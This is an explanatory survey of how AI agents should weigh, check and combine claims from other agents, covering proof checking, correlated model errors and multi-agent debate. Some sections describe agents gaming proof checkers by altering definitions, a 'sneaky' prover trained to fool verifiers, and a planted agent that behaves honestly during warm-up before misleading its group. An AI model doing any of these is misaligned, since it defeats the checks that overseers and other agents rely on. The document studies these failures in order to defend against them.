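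Suppose the sender reports how urgent its patch is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level of urgency is equally likely. The receiver wants to give the patch exactly the priority it deserves, but the sender wants 0.1 more. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would add 0.1 to each one. The receiver would expect this and stop taking the figures at face value, so the sender's reports cannot stay both exact and honest.

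A vaguer message can still give the receiver useful information. Suppose the sender says "low" if the urgency is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver then gives the patch a priority equal to the average urgency in that range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true urgency is 0.3, the sender wants a priority of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so it has no preference. At lower urgencies the priority it wants is closer to 0.15, so it prefers "low", and at higher urgencies it prefers "high". Neither side has a reason to change, and the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031.

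The more the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's, the fewer distinctions the sender can make. In this example, it can use up to seven different messages if it wants 0.01 more than the receiver, three if it wants 0.05 more, and two if it wants 0.1 more. If it wants at least 0.25 more, its messages carry no information. Economists call this babbling, and it is always a possible outcome, even when interests align, because a receiver that ignores every message gives the sender no reason to say anything meaningful.

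If a sender's operator earns a fee for every merge and loses nothing when a patch fails, the sender has an incentive to get the patch merged whether or not it works. It will claim a fix every time, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. The MIT lecture gives the example of an employer asking a job applicant whether they are a good worker.

The result applies when talk is free and nobody can check it, and the receiver knows the sender's bias. Changing those conditions can make claims informative again. Suppose the operator earns a fee of 1 per merge but forfeits a deposit of 6 if the patch fails. Submitting a patch that works with probability *p* is then worth 1 − 6(1 − *p*) to the operator, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 5/6, the same threshold the receiver uses. This arrangement requires someone to decide whether a patch has failed, and operators who can afford the deposit.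 It also doesn't help when a sender is sincerely overconfident.

### Whether models notice a speaker's motives

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models take motives into account. In their first experiment, two copies of a model estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots were in a picture. The second copy, which had a harder picture with the same answer, then saw either advice from the first copy or the first copy's own answer, which it had secretly "spied" on. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also shifted them less when the two copies were competing. Asking the models to reason first made them shift their estimates further in every condition, much further than people do.

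The second experiment used recommendations for products in finance, property and medicine. The recommender ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and stood to gain anything from nothing to a large reward. The models rated each recommender's trustworthiness, the attraction of the reward and the quality of the product. Wu and colleagues then compared the product ratings with a formula for a rational listener, which assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's benefit against their own:

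joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, which ranges from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. A correlation of 1 with the formula would mean that a model's product ratings followed perfectly from its own assessment of the speaker.

| Models | Correlation with the rational listener |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | 0.79 to 0.91 |
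| Reasoning models o1 and o3-mini | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was advising a user who had received the recommendation.

The third experiment replaced these tidy stories with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B all fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but to no more than 0.31. With that sentence, the models did better on the shortest messages than on the longest, which suggests that the extra text in longer messages distracted them.

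These correlations measure consistency with a formula, so a low score does not prove that a model was fooled. The model may have judged the product from details in the message that the formula leaves out. Every speaker in the third experiment was also a paid promoter, so their incentives probably varied less than in the second, and less variation by itself tends to lower a correlation. The models are old by now, but the results agree with Anthropic's 2026 finding that its models understood that sources have incentives but did not act on it unprompted. The results also suggest asking about the sender's motives in a separate, short query before judging the claim.

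### Finding the liar among four scouts

Anthropic's experiment with scouts tested whether a model can work out which sender is unreliable. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, who each reported on part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

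Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85 percent of its decisions correctly on the route task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

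A listener could apply the Beta formula with a few lines of code that keep counts for each scout. The models instead had to notice the contradictions, remember which scouts had caused them and use this in later decisions. Epistemic Context Learning, covered in the section on training, teaches models to judge their peers from such histories.

The liar in this experiment was also fairly easy to catch because it lied at a constant rate from the start. A scout that told the truth for nine decisions and lied about the tenth would have defeated the second policy as well. Anthropic argues that human societies rely on institutions to handle such cases. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents, by contrast, start with "no reputation to lose".

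### Trusting one's own group

Models also respond to facts about senders that don't indicate how reliable they are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine sets, ranging from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers varied only the group to which the seven belonged and counted how often a model switched to that answer.

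| Description of the seven participants | Model's own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants (own group) or humans (other group) | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or a different one | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The figure was 13.3 percent when no groups were mentioned. It rose for the model's own family and fell for humans, but neither change was statistically significant. People show a much stronger version of the same bias. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority came from a person's own group, and fell to 8 percent when it came from the other group.

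The colours are the clearest case, because an arbitrary colour isn't evidence of competence or honesty. For model families, the bias probably runs in the wrong direction, because models from one family are likely to share mistakes and their agreement should usually count for less. The lower figures for other groups don't show vigilance either, because a model that discounts Group Green for its colour would presumably also ignore it when it was right.

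Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7 percent when there were no groups, and made most of the group effects too small to detect. Describing the other participants as safety-aligned changed how much the models conformed overall, but they still favoured their own group. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to belong to the receiver's model family. The receiver can prevent that by leaving group labels out of what the judging model reads and using ordinary code to apply the sender's track record afterwards.

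## Checking the claim itself

Given the sender's record of eight good patches in ten, today's patch has a 0.75 probability of being good, which is below the 0.83 needed for a merge. Because the record covers only earlier patches, the receiver has to examine this one to learn more about it. The ways of doing so range from almost effortless to very laborious.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | For the patch | What it establishes | What it misses |
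|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with what the receiver knows | Compare the files the sender says it changed with those in the patch | The claim does not contradict known facts | Any falsehood that fits those facts |
| Looking up the cited source | Open the test log | The source exists and supports the claim | Errors in the source |
| An independent source | Read what another team found when it tried the patch | Someone else reached the same conclusion separately | Errors that both sources share |
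| Rerunning the work | Run the project's tests again | The sender's procedure gives the result it reported | Faults in the procedure |
| New tests | Attack the patched program as an intruder would | The program behaves correctly on the inputs tried | Every other input |
| Formal proof | Prove that no input can trigger the flaw | The stated property holds for every input | Mistakes in the statement |

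This order is only rough, since a good test can take less effort and give stronger evidence than a careless second opinion. The easiest checks are still worth doing first because they can make the others unnecessary. If the log shows that the tests passed on version 1 but the sender submitted version 2, the receiver can send the patch back without running anything.

Rerunning the work is harder when a language model did it, because the model may answer differently the second time. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) avoids this by requiring both agents to use identical hardware and software, so that the same model with the same settings produces the same text. The checker gives the model the original prompt and the first part of the answer, lets it continue, and compares the result with the sender's text.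 In the paper's test, a full answer of 792 tokens (words or parts of words) took 32.13 seconds to produce, while regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds.

If a sender has altered 2 of an answer's 20 segments and ten checkers each pick one segment at random, the chance that at least one of them finds an alteration is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. At the speeds Chong and colleagues measured, the ten checks take about 21 seconds in total, so each checker saves a lot of time but the group saves little. A match proves only that the named model wrote the text. If that model wrongly concluded that the patch works, every rerun will repeat the mistake.

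### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a security specialist can tell for certain whether the patch works, at a cost of 0.5. The receiver pays this either way, then merges the patch if it is good and rejects it if it is bad. The expected value is 2*p* − 0.5, and the check is worth buying if this beats both alternatives:

better than rejecting unchecked: 2*p* − 0.5 > 0, so *p* > 0.25

better than merging unchecked: 2*p* − 0.5 > 12*p* − 10, so *p* < 0.95

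If the patch has a 0.75 chance of working, hiring the specialist is worth 1.0 on average, compared with 0 for rejecting the patch and −1 for merging it unchecked. The specialist is worth the fee only when that chance is between 0.25 and 0.95. Below that range it is better to reject the patch, and above it to merge unchecked. The check is most valuable at the merge threshold, where rejecting and merging unchecked are worth the same, so the receiver should never pay more than its value there, 1.67.

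The range depends on the stakes. If the patch is going only into the test copy, where a bad patch loses 1, the specialist is worth hiring only between 0.25 and 0.50. At 0.75 the receiver should try the patch without hiring the specialist.

Most checks are imperfect. Take a test that passes 95 percent of good patches and 20 percent of bad ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and a fail has one of 0.05/0.80 = 1/16. Starting from 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, a pass raises the probability to about 0.93 and a fail lowers it to about 0.16. The receiver therefore merges after a pass and rejects after a fail, which is worth

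0.75 × 0.95 × 2 − 0.25 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.925

before the cost of the test. That is slightly less than the specialist is worth after the fee, so the specialist is the better buy here even if the test is free.

The receiver can also use both the test and the specialist. A patch that passes the test has a 0.93 probability of being good, just under the 0.95 threshold, so it is still worth showing to the specialist. Testing first saves the specialist's fee on the 24 percent of patches that fail, but it also rejects a few good ones. Using both is worth 1.044, so adding the test is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.044.

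A check is useless if no result would change the decision. If the receiver had started from a probability of 0.50, a passed test would have raised the odds to only 4.75 to 1, just short of the 5 to 1 it needs to accept the patch, so it would have rejected the patch whatever the result.

The two pass rates must also come from patches like the ones the receiver gets. If the sender runs the project's tests and submits only patches that pass, good and bad patches will both pass again, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The receiver learns more from tests the sender has not seen.

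### Proofs that a computer can check

A test tries some inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them, and each step of the proof is precise enough for a program to verify. Many recent proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean. The converted library passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

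Lean suits a receiver that does not trust the sender, because a small program called the kernel checks each step and nobody has to read the proof. Checking can still take a lot of computing. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how a mathematician ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

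The receiver still has to read the theorem's statement, because that is all the proof establishes. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ, so the statement is false. Nobody can prove a false statement, so a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will then go through.

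Sometimes the proof establishes a different result from the one claimed. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code stated it, but a receiver told only that a result "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it did.

### How to check a proof from an untrusted agent

An agent under pressure to produce a proof may also cheat, for example by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, had models attempt 492 open conjectures about number sequences and built the checking around this risk. It uses three containers, which are sealed-off computing environments, none with network access:

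1. The agent works in the first container. Only the text of its proof leaves, so tampering with its own copy of Lean gains it nothing.
2. The second container compiles the proof with a clean copy of Lean. This happens separately because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
3. The third container compares the compiled proof with Adamczewski's own copy of the statement. The theorem and its definitions must match, the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a fresh kernel replays every step.

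Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures. With a second checking program, Comparator, the count was 144. Comparator did not confirm the proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to check.

This check does not use the sender's own report of success. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with agents that rewrite their own code. A fixed program that the agents cannot alter rechecks every proof without relying on the agents' reports about themselves.

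*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) adds a reviewer, a fresh model session that sees the statement and the proof but not the working of the agent that wrote the proof. The reviewer looks for weakened statements and altered definitions. In one example, "greatest element of a set" is redefined to mean just "element of a set", which leaves the theorem looking the same. The system accepts a proof only if the reviewer and the automatic checks both approve the same file, and it uses a digital fingerprint to confirm the match. On 672 competition problems, writing a proof cost an average of $3.52 and reviewing it cost an average of $1.20.

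With Comparator, a person needs to read only one short file. For example, Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, hosts a proof of a result about distances between points. A reader who agrees that the proof's challenge file states the right theorem can run Comparator and ignore the rest of the code. Comparator's page on Reservoir lists the conditions for this guarantee. They include that the kernel is correct and that the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the challenge file.

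Lean's kernel has not always been correct. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian recounts that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that worked only because of a kernel bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could have exploited the bug even against Comparator. A second checker that other people wrote from scratch makes such an attack less likely to succeed, though an attacker might find a bug in each checker.

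Even a sound proof covers only its own theorem. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean checked that one such space exists. The accompanying papers contain further results that the Lean theorem does not cover, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. They also prove the main result in two ways, only one of which has a Lean proof so far (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). A receiving agent should therefore record each result as a separate claim with its own status.

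To prove that the patch works, somebody would first have to state formally what it should guarantee, perhaps that "the program never reads memory outside this block". A proof would then rule out such reads for every input, but not other flaws. Most programs have no such formal specification, so for now most receivers will have to rely on tests.

### Training senders to give answers that others can check

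A correct answer can still be hard to check, so some researchers train the sender to give answers that are easier to check. The usual method is a prover-verifier game, in which one model (the prover) learns to give answers that a weaker model (the verifier) can reliably judge. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for yes-or-no questions.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They included the sneaky prover because a verifier trained only on honest solutions could rely on superficial signs of quality. During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder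 to fool.

The results partly carried over to people. Human checkers with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky one's. The same training also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and a receiver cannot tell from a clear, persuasive answer which kind of prover wrote it. The method is most useful to a developer who trains both the sender and the receiver, and it offers little protection against a stranger's agent.

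Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it correct less often, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the job between a solver, trained only to find correct solutions, and a translator, trained to rewrite them in a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that the game's equilibria are exactly the translators that are both faithful to the solver and checkable, and its experiments found no legibility tax.

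Without any special training, a sender can make a patch easier to check by supplying a test that fails on the old program and passes on the new one, and by identifying the line that let the attacker in. The receiver can run that test in seconds, but it should also add some of its own.

### Where in a chain to check

When several agents will build on a claim, it is usually best to check it when it first enters the chain. Suppose three agents are each about to do one unit of work that is useless if the patch fails, and the patch has a 0.75 probability of working. The specialist's check takes 0.5 units whether it happens before or after that work, but waiting until the agents finish wastes an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units of their work. Just before an irreversible action, the receiver should also confirm that it has the version that passed the check.

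*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later agents catch the errors of earlier ones in 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent answered a question on one of ten topics, such as DNA or the Roman Empire, after reading the answers before it. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored it from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

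But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues found part of the reason by following individual claims from one agent to the next. Of these claims, 35 percent were corrected and 19 percent were weakened, but 21 percent were errors that survived and 7 percent were errors that got worse. Another 15 percent disappeared or were "overcorrected", which includes true claims that an agent changed for the worse. An agent that leaves "the patch closes the flaw" out of its summary makes one fewer unsupported claim, but it also gives the next agent less information.

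The drop in hallucination may be partly due to differences between the models, not just to the chain. The average scores for the three models match those for the three positions, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. A comparison of different orders helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last, so reading earlier answers probably helped. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored about 0.27, so the choice of final model mattered too.

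Another agent's opinion is a weak check if that agent has no new evidence. The most accurate method in the study was a single agent that looked up documents before answering. It scored between 0.80 and 0.82 (the paper gives two figures), compared with 0.79 for a single agent without documents and 0.77 for the chain.

### Corrections that arrive late

Checking takes time, and the group may have changed its mind before the result arrives. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows mathematically how this delay can make matters worse. The effect is like that of a shower that responds slowly to the tap. You turn up the heat because the water is cold, turn it up again when nothing happens, and then get scalded.

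In the simplest version of Itkin's model, all the agents share the same error *e*, and in each round a checker pushes them back by a fraction β of the error they had *d* rounds earlier:

new *e* = current *e* − β × (*e* from *d* rounds earlier)

Suppose the error starts at 1 and β is 0.5. The error halves every round if there is no delay. With a delay of five rounds, the checker keeps responding to the original error after the agents have corrected it. The error reaches zero in the second round, falls to −2.25 by the seventh, and then swings back and forth more and more widely.

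With a delay of *d* rounds, the error shrinks to zero only if β is below 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)). That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. Agents should therefore apply corrections more gently when they take longer to arrive.

It is less clear whether real agents behave this way. Itkin had groups of language models estimate numbers. Outside code calculated the delayed correction, and the prompt told the models to follow it. In five of six models, the error varied significantly more with a five-round delay than with none. For Qwen3.6-35B, it varied nearly five times as much. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the rule that causes the swings. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, a model did the checking without that rule. The results were inconclusive about whether delay made errors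 more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

The paper's own revision shows why a receiver should record when it heard a claim. The June 2026 version, titled *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, stated in its abstract that the swings disappear when agents answer factual questions from evidence. The September revision no longer makes this claim. An agent that stored the June claim as fact would now be wrong about what the research shows.

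The version number in the patch's claim record helps an agent handle late corrections, because a report that version 1 failed doesn't show whether version 3 works.

### Claims that no cheap check can settle

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a password or a route shorter than 100 kilometres. Adamczewski notes that most open problems in mathematics are not like this, because they ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can test. Many everyday claims are also hard to check. The receiver can test whether a known attack still works, but not whether "nobody will find another way in". It also has no quick way to check that a design will be easy to maintain or that a sender will keep a promise.

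When a claim is hard to check in full, the receiving agent can often split it and check part of it. For example, "the patch closes the flaw" might be split into "the published attack now fails", which takes a minute to test, and "no variation of the attack succeeds", which could take weeks. If the first part passes its test, the whole claim is more likely to be true, but the receiver should not record the second part as checked.

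The receiver can also limit the harm from a mistake. Keeping the old version ready and watching for trouble might cut the loss from a bad merge from 10 to 4. The threshold for accepting then falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and at a probability of 0.75 the merge gains 0.5 on average. This works only if the receiver would notice the failure in time, which is doubtful for a security flaw that an intruder can exploit quietly.

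The receiver can also wait if the evidence is likely to improve and the flaw is not urgent. If it must decide now, cannot limit the damage and has no check worth running, it should reject a patch at 0.75. But it can first ask whether other agents have tried the patch. Their reports add more if each agent tested the patch itself.

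## Combining claims from several senders

Suppose two reviewers have each tried the patch without talking to anyone. Both approve 80 percent of good patches and 20 percent of bad ones, so each approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. The receiver starts with a 0.75 probability that the patch is good, or odds of 3 to 1, and multiplies the odds by 4 for each approval.

| Reports | Odds that the patch works | Probability | Average value of merging |
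|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's claim alone | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| One approval | 12 to 1 | 0.92 | +1.08 |
| Two approvals | 48 to 1 | 0.98 | +1.76 |

One approval is enough for a merge, but the receiver may still want to ask the other reviewer. If that reviewer rejects the patch, the odds fall back to 3 to 1 and the receiver should not merge. A rejection happens about a quarter of the time, and not merging then avoids an average loss of 1, so the second opinion is worth up to 0.25.

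Multiplying the odds is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If both reviewers just repeat what the sender told them, they approve bad patches as often as good ones. Each approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 0.75.

Even partial copying greatly weakens a reviewer's approval as evidence. A reviewer that copies the sender half the time and tests the patch the other half will approve 90 percent of the good patches the sender vouches for and 60 percent of the bad ones. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the odds that the patch is good to 4.5 to 1, just short of the 5 to 1 needed for a merge.

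Reviewers that never communicate can still make the same mistake, for example by running the same inadequate tests. The receiver can use the "basis" field in the claim record to identify reports that share a basis and count them as one.

### How many voices a group is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent voices a group of *n* agents is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

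Here *r* is the average correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always err together. Three agents with *r* = 0.9 count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07, independent agents. Adding agents helps less and less, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

The formula measures how precise an average of the agents' answers is, so it does not convert directly into odds. For two reviewers, the receiver can calculate the odds from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If the reviewers wrongly approve bad patches at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both approve the same bad patch is:

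*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The same calculation works for good patches. With the two reviewers above, it gives:

| Correlation | Both approve a good patch | Both approve a bad patch | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.98 |
| 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.92 |

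At a correlation of 0.9, the second approval adds almost nothing to the first.

### How far different models share errors

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent reviews. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, the figure in the table, and together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the method could use the correct answers.

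Kohli's figures may overstate the problem. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the test by design included sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors were probably reasonable readings.

But models also share errors on questions with clearer answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 percent, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together.

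In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so their three forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from a different study. Part of the correlation between the models comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

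Different company names are weak evidence that two models make independent errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9 percent of false statements in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 percent in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier,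 different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

The formula above shows that a more accurate second reviewer can catch more bad patches than a less accurate one from a different family. If two reviewers from one family each approve 20 percent of bad patches, with a correlation of 0.36, then 9.8 percent of bad patches will get past both. If one is replaced with a reviewer from another family that approves 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.26, the figure rises to 10.8 percent.

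Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The receiver asks each reviewer separately whether the patch closes the flaw and whether it leaves the flaw open. A reviewer that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If two reviewers do this on the same patch, they share an error. The method misses reviewers that are wrong but consistent.

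### What discussion does to agreement

Fairly independent reviewers become less independent once they read each other's answers. Batra and colleagues compared a majority vote on three agents' first answers with a vote after three rounds of debate, and also compared debate with their reflection control. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
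| Accuracy: debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate improved accuracy at most slightly, and it led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer more often. When two agents agreed at the start and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the majority's original answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

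Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36 percent when agents only reflected. After debate, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voices, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection alone.

The number can be low even if debate did not make the answers worse. Agents that always agree are either all right or all wrong, so they count as one voice even if they are usually right. Their unanimous verdict may also draw on everything the members found. The receiver should therefore weigh the verdict by how often such groups are right, not by how many members agree. To get three separate reports, it has to collect them before the reviewers read each other's.

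Discussion can also lead a group to miss a correct answer that one agent already had. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of a small model. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group answered correctly by vote. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each agent correct itself alone, and was no more accurate.

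### One agent that never changes its view

In 1990 the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how opinions spread through a group. In its plain form, agent *i* revises its view *b* in each round like this:

*bᵢ*(next round) = *γᵢsᵢ* + (1 − *γᵢ*) Σⱼ *wᵢⱼbⱼ*(this round)

Here *sᵢ* is the agent's initial view and *γᵢ* (gamma) is its stubbornness, from 0 for an agent that only follows others to 1 for one that never changes its view. The weight *wᵢⱼ* is how much attention agent *i* gives agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

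Suppose three agents are discussing a bad patch. Agent A always gives it a 0.95 probability of working. B and C start at 0.30, have no stubbornness, and divide their attention equally between the other two agents. After one round, B and C are both at 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.63. The next three rounds take them to 0.79, 0.87 and 0.91, and they keep getting closer to 0.95. They pass the merge threshold of 0.83 in the third round, although no agent has presented any evidence.

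If B and C had a stubbornness of 0.5, they would settle at 0.52 and reject the patch. But the formula doesn't account for whether A is right, so B and C would settle at the same value even if A were the only agent that had tested the patch.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) compared real conversations between agents with a slightly fuller version of this model, which also gives weight to an agent's latest view. They put four to eight agents in a group and told one to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents discussed everyday reasoning questions and the choice of software tools for ten rounds, and reported a probability for each option in each round.

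Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to the conversations of six language models and found that it accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' views. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it predicted the last three with a score of 0.77 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. These predictions are less impressive than they look because opinions usually settle within ten rounds, and views that have stopped changing are easy to predict.

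The attacker's position made a large difference. In groups of six, it turned 65 percent of the honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one when all messages passed through it at the centre. The figure was 33 percent when all the agents talked to each other, and 24 percent when the attacker sat at the edge of a group with an honest centre. Many systems have one coordinating agent at the centre, so its claims deserve particular care.

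### Adjusting trust during a discussion

Abedini and colleagues gave unreliable agents less weight to limit the attacker's influence. The system's owner gave the group ten warm-up questions with known answers and set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy before discussion, so 80 percent accuracy gave a score of 0.64. The owner then put these scores next to the agents' messages and told the agents to follow the answer with the most trust behind it.

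The table gives the share of honest agents that the attacker turned from right to wrong.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker honest at first | Warm-up and later checks, attacker honest at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

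The warm-up worked well against an attacker that was wrong from the start. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions honestly earned a high score and then did far more damage than it could have without the defence. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

The defence also needs questions with known answers, which the owner of an open network may not have. When reviewers are judging patches, the owner could mix in old patches whose outcomes it knows, as long as the reviewers cannot recognise them.

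### Weighting by stated confidence

Another option is to give more weight to agents that are more confident. A system called ReConcile, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, chooses the answer *y* with the largest total of

Σ *w*(*cⱼ*), added up over the agents *j* that voted for *y*.

Here *cⱼ* is an agent's stated confidence, and the function *w* adjusts it because agents use confidence scales differently.

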